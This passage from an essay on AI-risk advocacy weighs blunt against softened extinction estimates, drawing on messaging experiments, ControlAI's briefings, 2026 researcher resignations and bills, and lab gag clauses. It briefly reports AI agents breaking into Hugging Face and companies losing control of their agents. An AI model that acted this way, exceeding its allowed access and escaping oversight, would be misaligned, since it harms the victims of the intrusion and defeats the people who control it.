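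But blunt language may have affected when the administration started its campaign, which came straight after several insiders had publicly warned of catastrophe. Michael could hardly have talked about death cults if nobody had mentioned extinction. If Coxon and Amodei had spoken only about hacking, the White House might have found the subject harder to mock. Bessent's worry about the banks suggests that some senior officials would have listened. They had been listening in May, though, and Sacks still stopped the order with one phone call.

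The effect of Amodei's description of the danger is also hard to separate from the effect of his request. Investors sold chip shares after he called for slower development, which directly threatened their profits. The shares would probably still have fallen if he had made the same request but called the risk "small but real".

The idea of weirdness points fits this episode better when applied to things other than extinction risk. Months before the memo, some of Anthropic's staff asked whether Amodei could meet the president. White House officials advised against it because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. The adviser who wrote the memo then filled it with references to shrimp, veganism and digital minds. An advocate who wants to be harder to caricature in a Republican office would gain more by keeping such causes out of her public work than by changing her stated risk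 estimate from 20% to "some risk".

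## What experiments show about extinction messages

Nobody can observe what would have happened in September 2026 if Dario Amodei had talked only about hacking, but experiments allow a similar comparison on a smaller scale. When researchers randomly assign messages to readers, the groups should otherwise be alike, so any large difference in their answers probably comes from the message. Several teams have compared messages about extinction with messages about AI's other harms. None of them had the same expert state her estimate to some people and soften it for others, then measured how much each group still trusted her after learning her actual estimate.

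### Does extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of extinction talk often say that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions on a different topic: existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

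The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. Concern about immediate harms didn't reliably fall. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. The larger third study found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

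So Ruth probably won't make a listener care less about hacking by mentioning extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result is about individuals, and that extinction talk could still affect which problems institutions fund or regulate. The headlines also had no single speaker whom readers could come to trust or distrust.

### Which harms move people to act?

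In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction, the theme closest to national security, did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups.

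This method ranks messages against each other. It can't show that the extinction message had no effect or a negative one, because there was no control group. People are also poor judges of what would make them act. In the same researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A British trial from March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports these scores:

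| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index scores each harm relative to the one that performed best. If so, extinction's score of 14 shows how it compares with that harm, not that 14% of readers acted or that the message put anyone off. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may explain why messages about a local data centre do better than messages about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. Reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did.

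Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and several others as recent supporters of the lab's work in general, so they may not have paid for this trial. A climate funder might welcome the trial's result for environmental damage, but preregistration and random assignment make it harder for a funder's preferences to affect that result.

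Talking about jobs instead of extinction may be a poor way to get people to act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment with 11,418 respondents in the United States, Germany and Italy. Political arguments about AI's economic effects moved respondents' policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to engage with petitions on Change.org. Measuring only policy support would have missed the effect on engagement.

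### What makes the danger believable

An extinction message can fail because listeners don't want to hear about extinction or because they don't believe it. The polling firm Engagious found signs of disbelief when it asked groups of conservatives and liberals to turn dials to show their reactions as they listened to scripts. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August. The July script said people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August script replaced those warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which most participants hadn't heard before, and participants stopped dismissing the danger as fearmongering.

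Engagious names no sponsor, and it didn't assign people to the two scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. So the improvement may not be entirely due to Hugging Face.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports similar results from an informal survey of how members of the American public responded to different arguments that AI is dangerous. The argument that experts are worried did worst. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised people's estimates most, ahead of arguments about dangerous new AI agents.

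Both results matter for Ruth, because "I think there is a 20% chance" is an appeal to her own authority. If listeners discount such appeals, lowering the number to 2% won't help. She may do better to keep the number and describe something that has already happened.

Results from live audiences are harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the talk, the 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median probability of 70% that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. But they had chosen to attend, the study had no comparison group, and the speaker, Nate Soares, is one of the paper's authors. AI experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave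 some of them readings on AI safety and found only a slight rise in concern, too weak to establish that the readings had any effect.

### What older experiments suggest

Researchers have tested more kinds of message on climate change than on AI. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message designed to provoke negative emotions raised people's willingness to share information by about 12%, more than any other intervention, but it also made them do less of a tedious task that funded tree planting. No intervention raised policy support by more than 2.6%. If people respond similarly to messages about AI, a frightening speech could be widely shared and still produce few volunteers.

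However, news may not have to be gloomy for people to share it. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 interventions on 7,624 people and found that stressing social relevance increased sharing of news articles the most.

Ruth might also worry that admitting uncertainty will make her listeners trust her less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range around a figure lowered trust only slightly, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. This favours "somewhere between 10 and 30%" over "it's very uncertain". But the figures were on subjects statisticians can measure, such as unemployment, and a range may lower trust more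 when the figure is a guess.

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether scientists lose credibility by taking sides. They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of several Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist, which ranged from reporting a finding to recommending a particular policy. The scientist's credibility was about the same in every version except the one where he called for more nuclear power stations, where it was lower. So the particular policy may have hurt his credibility more than the advocacy itself did. Ruth could take some comfort from this, although none of the posts contained a claim as alarming as a one-in-five chance of extinction.

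### Why these results don't settle Ruth's choice

Almost all of these studies used members of the public, usually from online panels. Even basic surveys of policymakers are rare. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, a survey of 690 local officials. Unlike panel members, legislators who hear an extinction warning have to consider party leaders, donors and the next election.

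Research by the consultancy Teneo offers a little evidence that the public and politicians respond alike. In *Persuasion with Precision*, Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) randomly assigned arguments in favour of AI to 2,004 British adults and also polled 102 members of parliament. The only argument that measurably changed public support for AI was the modest promise of better public services, such as shorter hospital waits, which raised support from 45% to 56%. The MPs also found this argument the most persuasive. Fewer than 2% of technology professionals could identify more than half of the arguments that the public or politicians found most compelling. AI researchers who feel sure that senators will dismiss an extinction warning may be no better at predicting reactions.

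Most of these experiments presented messages without a rebuttal, but a real witness often testifies alongside someone who disagrees. A commenter on AI Impacts noticed that arguments for AI risk made people less worried rather than more when its survey paired them with counterarguments. Support for regulation seems to hold up better against objections than belief in the danger does. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) paired most of its policy options with the strongest objection to each, and voters still preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban.

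Most participants also saw only one message, once. A campaign repeats its message for months, and listeners may get used to a frightening claim or tire of it. Researchers can at least test messages outside survey panels. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion to test social media wording on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities.

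The most serious gap in these studies is that they measure support for policies rather than trust in the person recommending them. Engagious found that people backed all six of its proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They could have distrusted the speaker and still wanted companies to have a "kill switch". Ruth therefore can't learn from these studies whether being frank would reduce her credibility, or how much credibility she would lose if someone revealed that she had softened her estimate.

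### The missing experiment

A better experiment would use one expert, possibly played by an actor, who privately puts the risk of extinction by 2050 at 20%. Researchers would record several versions of her testimony, changing only what she says about extinction and keeping the same evidence about hacking and the same request for an audit law. Each participant would watch one randomly assigned version, then rate how much they trust her and give their own estimate of the risk.

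A few weeks later, half of each group would read a news story saying that she tells colleagues the risk is 20%. The other half would read something unrelated, to show how much trust fades without the story. Everyone would then rate her again. The table shows what the results might look like, using invented trust scores out of 100.

| What she says about extinction | Trust at first | Trust after the story | Highest chance of exposure at which softening pays |
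|---|---|---|---|
| "About 20%" | 50 | 50 | – |
| "A small but real risk" | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| "About 2%" | 62 | 20 | 29% |
| Nothing | 64 | 54 | Any |

The last column comes from a short calculation. Let *F* be trust in the frank expert, *S* trust in the softened version before exposure, and *R* trust in it afterwards. If the chance of exposure is *q*, softening leaves her more trusted on average when:

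(1 − *q*)*S* + *qR* > *F*

When *R* is lower than *F*, this means *q* must be less than (*S* − *F*) / (*S* − *R*). In the invented results, saying nothing about extinction would be safe even if exposure were certain, because people trust her more after the story than they trust the frank expert. Real results might show the opposite. The earlier example of Ruth addressing a legislature assumed that she would lose all her support if exposed, and this experiment would measure the effect of exposure instead.

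Experiments should measure how large participants think the risk is, as well as how much they trust the expert. If the softened version wins trust but leaves people thinking the risk is near zero, it has failed to warn them. Participants should also rate an unfamiliar second AI researcher, to show whether exposing one expert damages trust in others. Half of the participants should hear an opponent reply to the testimony.

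Running this experiment on the public would be cheap. To detect a small effect of one-fifth of a standard deviation, researchers need about 400 people per group. Testing four versions with two news stories requires eight groups, or about 3,200 people. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, so recruitment might cost around $26,000, plus more to replace people who drop out before the second survey and to add the opponent's reply.

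A study of legislators would have to be smaller. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, and if one in ten took part, researchers could compare only two versions with similar precision. The most useful pair would be "about 20%" and "a small but real risk", since few people defend saying 2%. Researchers would have to tell the legislators beforehand that the expert is fictional, because otherwise the study itself could mislead them about a real danger. Besides asking about trust, researchers could offer each legislator a real briefing on AI risk and count how many accept.

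## What happened when people spoke bluntly to legislators and the public

Nobody has tested blunt warnings against softened ones on legislators, but some people have told legislators plainly that AI could kill everyone, and we can look at what happened next. Unlike most of the experiments, these cases involve real politicians. But they have no comparison group, and most of the reports come from people who want bluntness to work.

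### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares argued for bluntness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker. They will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if she seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she treats the danger as obvious and serious.

He also suspects that many advocates mistake their own discomfort for a bad reception. Suppose Ruth looks down at her notes, apologises and mumbles that she puts the risk at 20%. The senator frowns, and she concludes that senators can't bear to hear the number. But she has only learned how one senator reacts to an embarrassed witness. To learn how senators react to the number itself, she would have to say it calmly to a different senator.

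Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the danger that worries you most. Ruth could do this politely, telling the senator that he needn't agree with her and that they can work together on other things in the meantime. But if her main fear is superintelligence, talking only about terrorists with bioweapons wouldn't count as courage. Soares thinks that making this switch makes it harder to come back a year later and say that everyone may die.

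Much of Nate Soares's evidence comes from responses to advance copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They sought endorsements from about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one cited a lack of time. People they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, mostly responded well too. Cold emails to celebrities got few replies, and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would yet do so publicly.

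Ruth should care most about the elected officials. Talk of extinction doesn't seem to have put them off, since they offered praise in private, but they seem to have stayed silent in public because they thought agreeing with it was risky.

Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction and to write a bill that addressed that threat. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that his advice was wrong, because even a mild bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought the mildness was part of the problem. Politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz were attacking AI rules as a brake on an ordinary industry, and requiring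 annual reports did little to show that the drafters thought everyone's lives were at risk.

Soares admits that both of them had read the same events as support for what they already believed. He recalls telling the authors that an explicit bill would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he says this memory could be hindsight.

### Objections from his readers

Some of the best objections came from people who share Soares's worry about AI. He had described a dinner at which an elected official was more frightened of superintelligence than the guests had dared to sound. One commenter replied that the story shows which beliefs officials will accept, not how confidently a speaker should express them. The commenter also couldn't see who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it if the bill had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied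 against it surely wouldn't have.

The same critic thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that he had begun meeting congressional staff in the summer of 2023, and that their response helped persuade him to write the book. His friend from SB 1047 still wasn't sure, because bluntness succeeding in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023. Another reader, who had worked on a report in 2023, remembered strong resistance to printing the words "extinction" and even "AGI".

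Confidence can also annoy people. One commenter warned against treating a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. The listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks he is stupid, and he will find it harder to ask for the speaker's reasons. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend a claim is obvious.

Someone with a p(doom) of 25% may also be unable to say "this is ridiculous and should stop" as firmly as someone at 90%. One commenter said that at 25%, a badly designed halt could make many possible futures worse, and compared this to Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah's regime to end and were in some sense right, but could not control how it ended. Ruth, at 20%, is in a similar position. She can state her estimate calmly without adopting Soares's certainty about what governments should do.

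The discussion also produced an argument against the common practice of softening an estimate by calling the risk small. A reader had noticed that many sceptics think AI safety advocates want them to worry about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and resent this as a trick. If Ruth calls her 20% "a small but real risk", she invites that suspicion.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The campaign group ControlAI has spoken bluntly to far more legislators than Soares has described meeting. It had no connections among British parliamentarians when it began contacting them in late 2024 to warn them about extinction from superintelligence. Its *2025 Impact report* says its staff do this "without mincing words".

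The most detailed account is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by a forum user called lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest. Their figures for the campaign come from ControlAI, so its success is in effect self-reported.

By 5 May 2026, about three full-time advisers had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office. The campaign's statement had 125 signatures, 93 from MPs and peers and 32 from members of the devolved legislatures. Among politicians who weren't already supporters, about 48.5% of those the advisers met signed afterwards. Even if each of the 160 meetings had been with a different politician who wasn't yet a supporter, that rate would account for only about 78 signatures, so many of the others presumably signed by email or before their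 meeting began. On 30 July, Fortune (2026) reported the latest count as "more than 125".

Signing committed these politicians to less than the briefings might suggest. The statement opens with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories themselves say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. They don't have to give a p(doom), support a ban or promise a vote.

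ControlAI therefore stated its fear frankly and asked for a modest measure, as Ruth could have done in front of her imaginary legislature. Nobody who signed can later complain that the campaign hid its real fear.

lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The closest is Zero Hour, which recruited 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years to support a climate and nature bill. That is roughly 45 a year, compared with about 94 a year for ControlAI. The authors class both requests as highly demanding, but backing a particular bill seems a larger commitment than signing ControlAI's statement. None of the comparisons tests bluntness either. Three equally hard-working advisers who talked only about fraud might have collected 50 signatures or 300.

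The politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. They were also mostly backbenchers and peers, who don't run the government. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 documented meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

Even so, the campaign is good evidence against the fear that legislators will end a meeting as soon as they hear the word "extinction". If ControlAI's figures are right, nearly half of the new people it met signed a statement containing that word.

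Many were also willing to go further. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit superintelligence in Britain. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The group was about three-quarters the size of the one that had signed the milder statement at Westminster by May, although the two may overlap only in part. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

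### The statements of September 2026

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He said both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure of competition, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems.

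Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that many executives and senior researchers "will couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He said he heard the same people express fear. He was well placed to hear such conversations, but his post named nobody, so readers couldn't compare anyone's private words with their public ones.

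His colleagues' replies gave the claim some support. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces them with timestamps, which show that Evan Hubinger answered within an hour and a half. Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% within a decade and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called the worry a common sentiment among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but he found the pace of development terrifying. People who agreed with Coxon had more reason to reply than people who didn't, so we can't tell from these posts how common his view was.

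Coxon's announcement had more than 170 million views by the following week, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and he appeared on CNN, CBS and Fox News. Zeteo criticized the insiders, asking "what took you all so long?" and mocking Hubinger for leading work on a plan that didn't exist. Anyone who moves from a softened estimate to a frank one is likely to face the same question.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that swarms of autonomous AI agents could take over the internet, and he proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

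Amodei's proposal drew criticism both for being too weak and for being too alarming. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said that slowing down would do nothing to remove the threat of extinction. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman who said in response to the essay that "fearmongering" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

### What legislators and voters did next

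Soares once struggled to get American legislators' attention, but they later started looking for people to explain the danger. He told the magazine *Intelligencer* that about six members came to a meeting planned with one representative and asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" The blogger Zvi, who quotes this account, also reports that reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book had already led Representative Greg Casar to take extinction seriously. This is some support for Soares's belief that a blunt message can prepare a politician to act later.

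A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Its witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests AI models. Zvi hadn't watched all two and a half hours, so he relied on the account of a viewer who posts as Tenobrus. Tenobrus thought the senators understood how a misaligned AI could help build a worse successor, and that they all wanted stricter liability and new laws quickly. One senator asked whether Congress should make such self-improvement illegal.

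Tenobrus was delighted by what he saw, but a different viewer might have been less hopeful. He noted that the senators took self-improving AI seriously without necessarily talking about extinction. They all knew about the attack on Hugging Face, and Senator Josh Hawley brought a slide about it. The senators might have responded in much the same way to a witness who discussed only that attack.

Voters also began to care more about AI. The pollster David Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. He also found that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. After the November elections, Wiblin judged in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that AI had been perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of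 the backlash that gave Democrats both houses. Some of that anger was about data centres and electricity bills, which Coxon hadn't mentioned in his warning.

### What had become law by December

Very little of this attention had turned into legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced bills on 23 and 24 September to ban superintelligence and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would stop companies from training any system with more than about 10²⁵ computing operations until the new department had staff and safety rules, and some reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Both bills were still in committee after the elections and will have to be reintroduced unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January.

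Critics have objected to the ban's details as well as its aim. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to prohibit. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before releasing a model.

In Britain, the government also rejected a "kill switch" power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further without government support.

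Investigators moved faster than legislators. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and the US Federal Trade Commission investigated OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking incidents. Both were responding to past incidents and could act without deciding whether extinction was likely.

### How much was candour and how much was timing?

Other researchers had resigned with public warnings before Coxon. Understanding AI compares him with two of them, neither of whom had nearly as much effect.

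| Researcher | Resigned from | Public warning |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI; testified in 2024 | He had "lost faith" that companies would make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" from AI and other risks |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | The people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the ..." |

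Coxon was the bluntest of the three. He said who might die and by when, while a listener could take Saunders to be worried about almost anything. But Coxon also spoke after a summer of news about AI companies losing control of their agents, and a senior colleague quickly confirmed what he said. The three cases differ in at least three ways, so we can't measure how much each difference contributed.

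Earlier blunt warnings give a little evidence about what candour achieves. Soares and Yudkowsky put "everyone dies" in the title of a 2025 book, and Kokotajlo had been giving a 70% chance of catastrophe since 2024. Both warnings reached some politicians, but candour by itself wasn't enough to make AI risk a subject for celebrity interviews.

The attack on Hugging Face doesn't seem to have been enough either. The public learned of it in July, within the year that Shor compared with one week. If his measure is reliable, that week's events added as much attention as the attack and everything else in the preceding year combined. Coxon wasn't responsible for all of those events, since Amodei's essay, the fall in chip shares and Trump's posts also kept AI in the news.

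The most likely explanation is that the summer's attacks made people ready to believe a blunt warning, and then Coxon and Hubinger gave them one. The Engagious dial tests, in which the Hugging Face story worked better than famous names, support this explanation.

Coxon probably deserves less credit for the bills. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the radio station LBC, that Coxon's warning woke up lawmakers around the world. But British MPs had already proposed emergency shutdown powers in March. In April, members of a House subcommittee described their fears about AI at a meeting that "took a turn toward the existential", according to Rep. Min's office in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described British and American bills on 8 September, before Coxon's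 posts had spread. His resignation may have won more supporters for these bills, which were already under way.

Ruth can't choose when the next accident happens. If she gives her 20% estimate now, people can look it up afterwards and see that she already held it. If she says "a small but real risk" until an accident and "20%" the day after, they may think she is exploiting the accident.

### The price of the attention

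The White House campaign against "doomers" began within days of these statements, and it could make AI laws harder to pass. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives in January. Even if all of them voted to override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them.

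Bluntness doesn't explain all of this. In May, months before Coxon resigned, Trump scrapped the order on reviewing new models. He might have vetoed a strong AI law even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The hostility also hadn't spread to all Republicans. Vice President JD Vance, who had complained about "hand-wringing" in 2025, told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Hawley was among the senators who questioned the witnesses about rogue AI. After the elections, Wiblin reported a poll in which almost 80% of Republicans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development, though the poll wasn't about extinction.

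Some measures might be popular enough to survive a veto. Wiblin suggests making companies protect their models from Chinese theft, and perhaps protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents to Congress. A legislator could vote for all of these while thinking the risk of extinction is zero. An advocate who had softened her estimate might have asked for the same measures, but legislators had come to hear about them mostly because people had spoken bluntly.

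## Why researchers keep quiet: employers, legal pressure and labels

In September 2026, legislators heard what some researchers had been telling each other for years. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report for the US government about worries inside the leading laboratories. The report's co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate".

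Contracts, legal threats, donors and fear of ridicule could all keep researchers from voicing their worries about AI. We can often show that a pressure exists by reading a contract or a court document. It is much harder to show that the pressure makes researchers understate the risk of extinction, because we would need to know what they privately believe.

### What contracts forbid

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. People who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and people who signed couldn't reveal that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry. After the news site Vox exposed the terms, Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back such equity from anyone and that he was embarrassed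 by the provision. The company then released most former employees from their promises.

Someone who signs a promise like this can still state a p(doom). If Ruth had signed one, she could tell a reporter that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone. But the reporter would then ask whether her old employer was making things worse, and she couldn't answer freely, so she might avoid the whole subject.

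In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. The Wall Street Journal's *AI-töötajad kardavad rääkida oma muredest, millist ohtu tehisaru inimkonnale kujutab*, an Estonian version of its report, says that they were current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They blamed confidentiality agreements, weak protection for whistleblowers and fear of retaliation for keeping people quiet. According to The Verge, they asked companies for four things:

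- no agreements that forbid criticism
- an anonymous way to report problems
- freedom to raise concerns in public
- no retaliation against people who do

Six of the 13 signatories stayed anonymous, which is decent evidence that they feared consequences but doesn't show whether the fear was justified. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed under his own name and still worked there two years later.

DeepMind has used a similar clause in Britain. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had just quit over Google's military work, posted a clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024, saying it "forbids any criticism forever". IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that other British staff then checked their contracts and some found the same words. A Google executive told them on 30 October that the company wouldn't enforce the clause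 against people who leave. Google has also stopped asking new employees to accept limits on criticism after they leave, but it hasn't changed existing contracts.

British law already voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as revealing a crime or a danger to health and safety. The law might not protect Ruth if she shares her 20% estimate, because a worker has to disclose information and a court could treat the estimate as opinion. One DeepMind employee suspected that the clause was unenforceable and existed "to basically intimidate people". Google responded, in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

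The clause evidently didn't stop Kirsch from talking about extinction. In September, while he still worked at DeepMind, he wrote publicly that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". He may have been unusually brave, though, and we wouldn't know about colleagues who read the same clause and kept quiet.

Employees also find it hard to judge how safe it is to complain inside their company. AIWI found that five of the six leading AI companies it reviewed didn't publish their whistleblowing policies. It rated only how open the companies were, so an unpublished policy could still be a good one.

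### Do laboratories discourage their staff from speaking?

Zvi claims that current employees of AI companies, especially Anthropic, are discouraged from discussing existential risk. He says this is mainly because of the culture around them, but sometimes because they can't get permission. He uses this to argue that warnings about extinction can't be marketing, since a company that wanted to spread them wouldn't censor its own staff. That would be a good argument if he had established the censorship, but he gives no example and no response from Anthropic.

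The public record partly contradicts him. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% while working at Anthropic. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that top researchers have "largely freewheeling" permission to post their opinions on X, and that some had openly criticised a political group that OpenAI's president was funding. The president dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi, "We have a lot of debate inside OpenAI, and that's a good thing."

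But Curi was describing some of the most sought-after scientists in the world, who could find another job within days. Companies have offered a few of them hundreds of millions of dollars. A junior researcher whose visa depends on her employer has much less freedom to speak, whatever the posting policy is. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which may have made junior staff more cautious.

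Some people still preferred anonymity after others spoke out in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) describes an Axios report from late November based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. The sources were discussing unreleased models, so they had reason to hide their names even if their employers would tolerate any p(doom) estimate. Insiders who dismiss extinction claims have also asked for anonymity.

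In a survey published in October, 82% of AI workers told Movchan Agency that they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity. Headlines called this silence about safety, but the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy" concerns, so a worker who kept quiet about a chatbot getting dates wrong could have answered yes. Staying silent in a meeting is also different from staying silent in front of a legislature, and the result depends on how Movchan found its respondents.

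### The frominside.ai interviews

In September 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews on frominside.ai in which current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic talk about superintelligence. Palisade has a position of its own. *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* (Volkov, 2025), written by its head of research, says that the organization builds demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers, and the interview website says that Palisade broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon.

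Nanda put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss.

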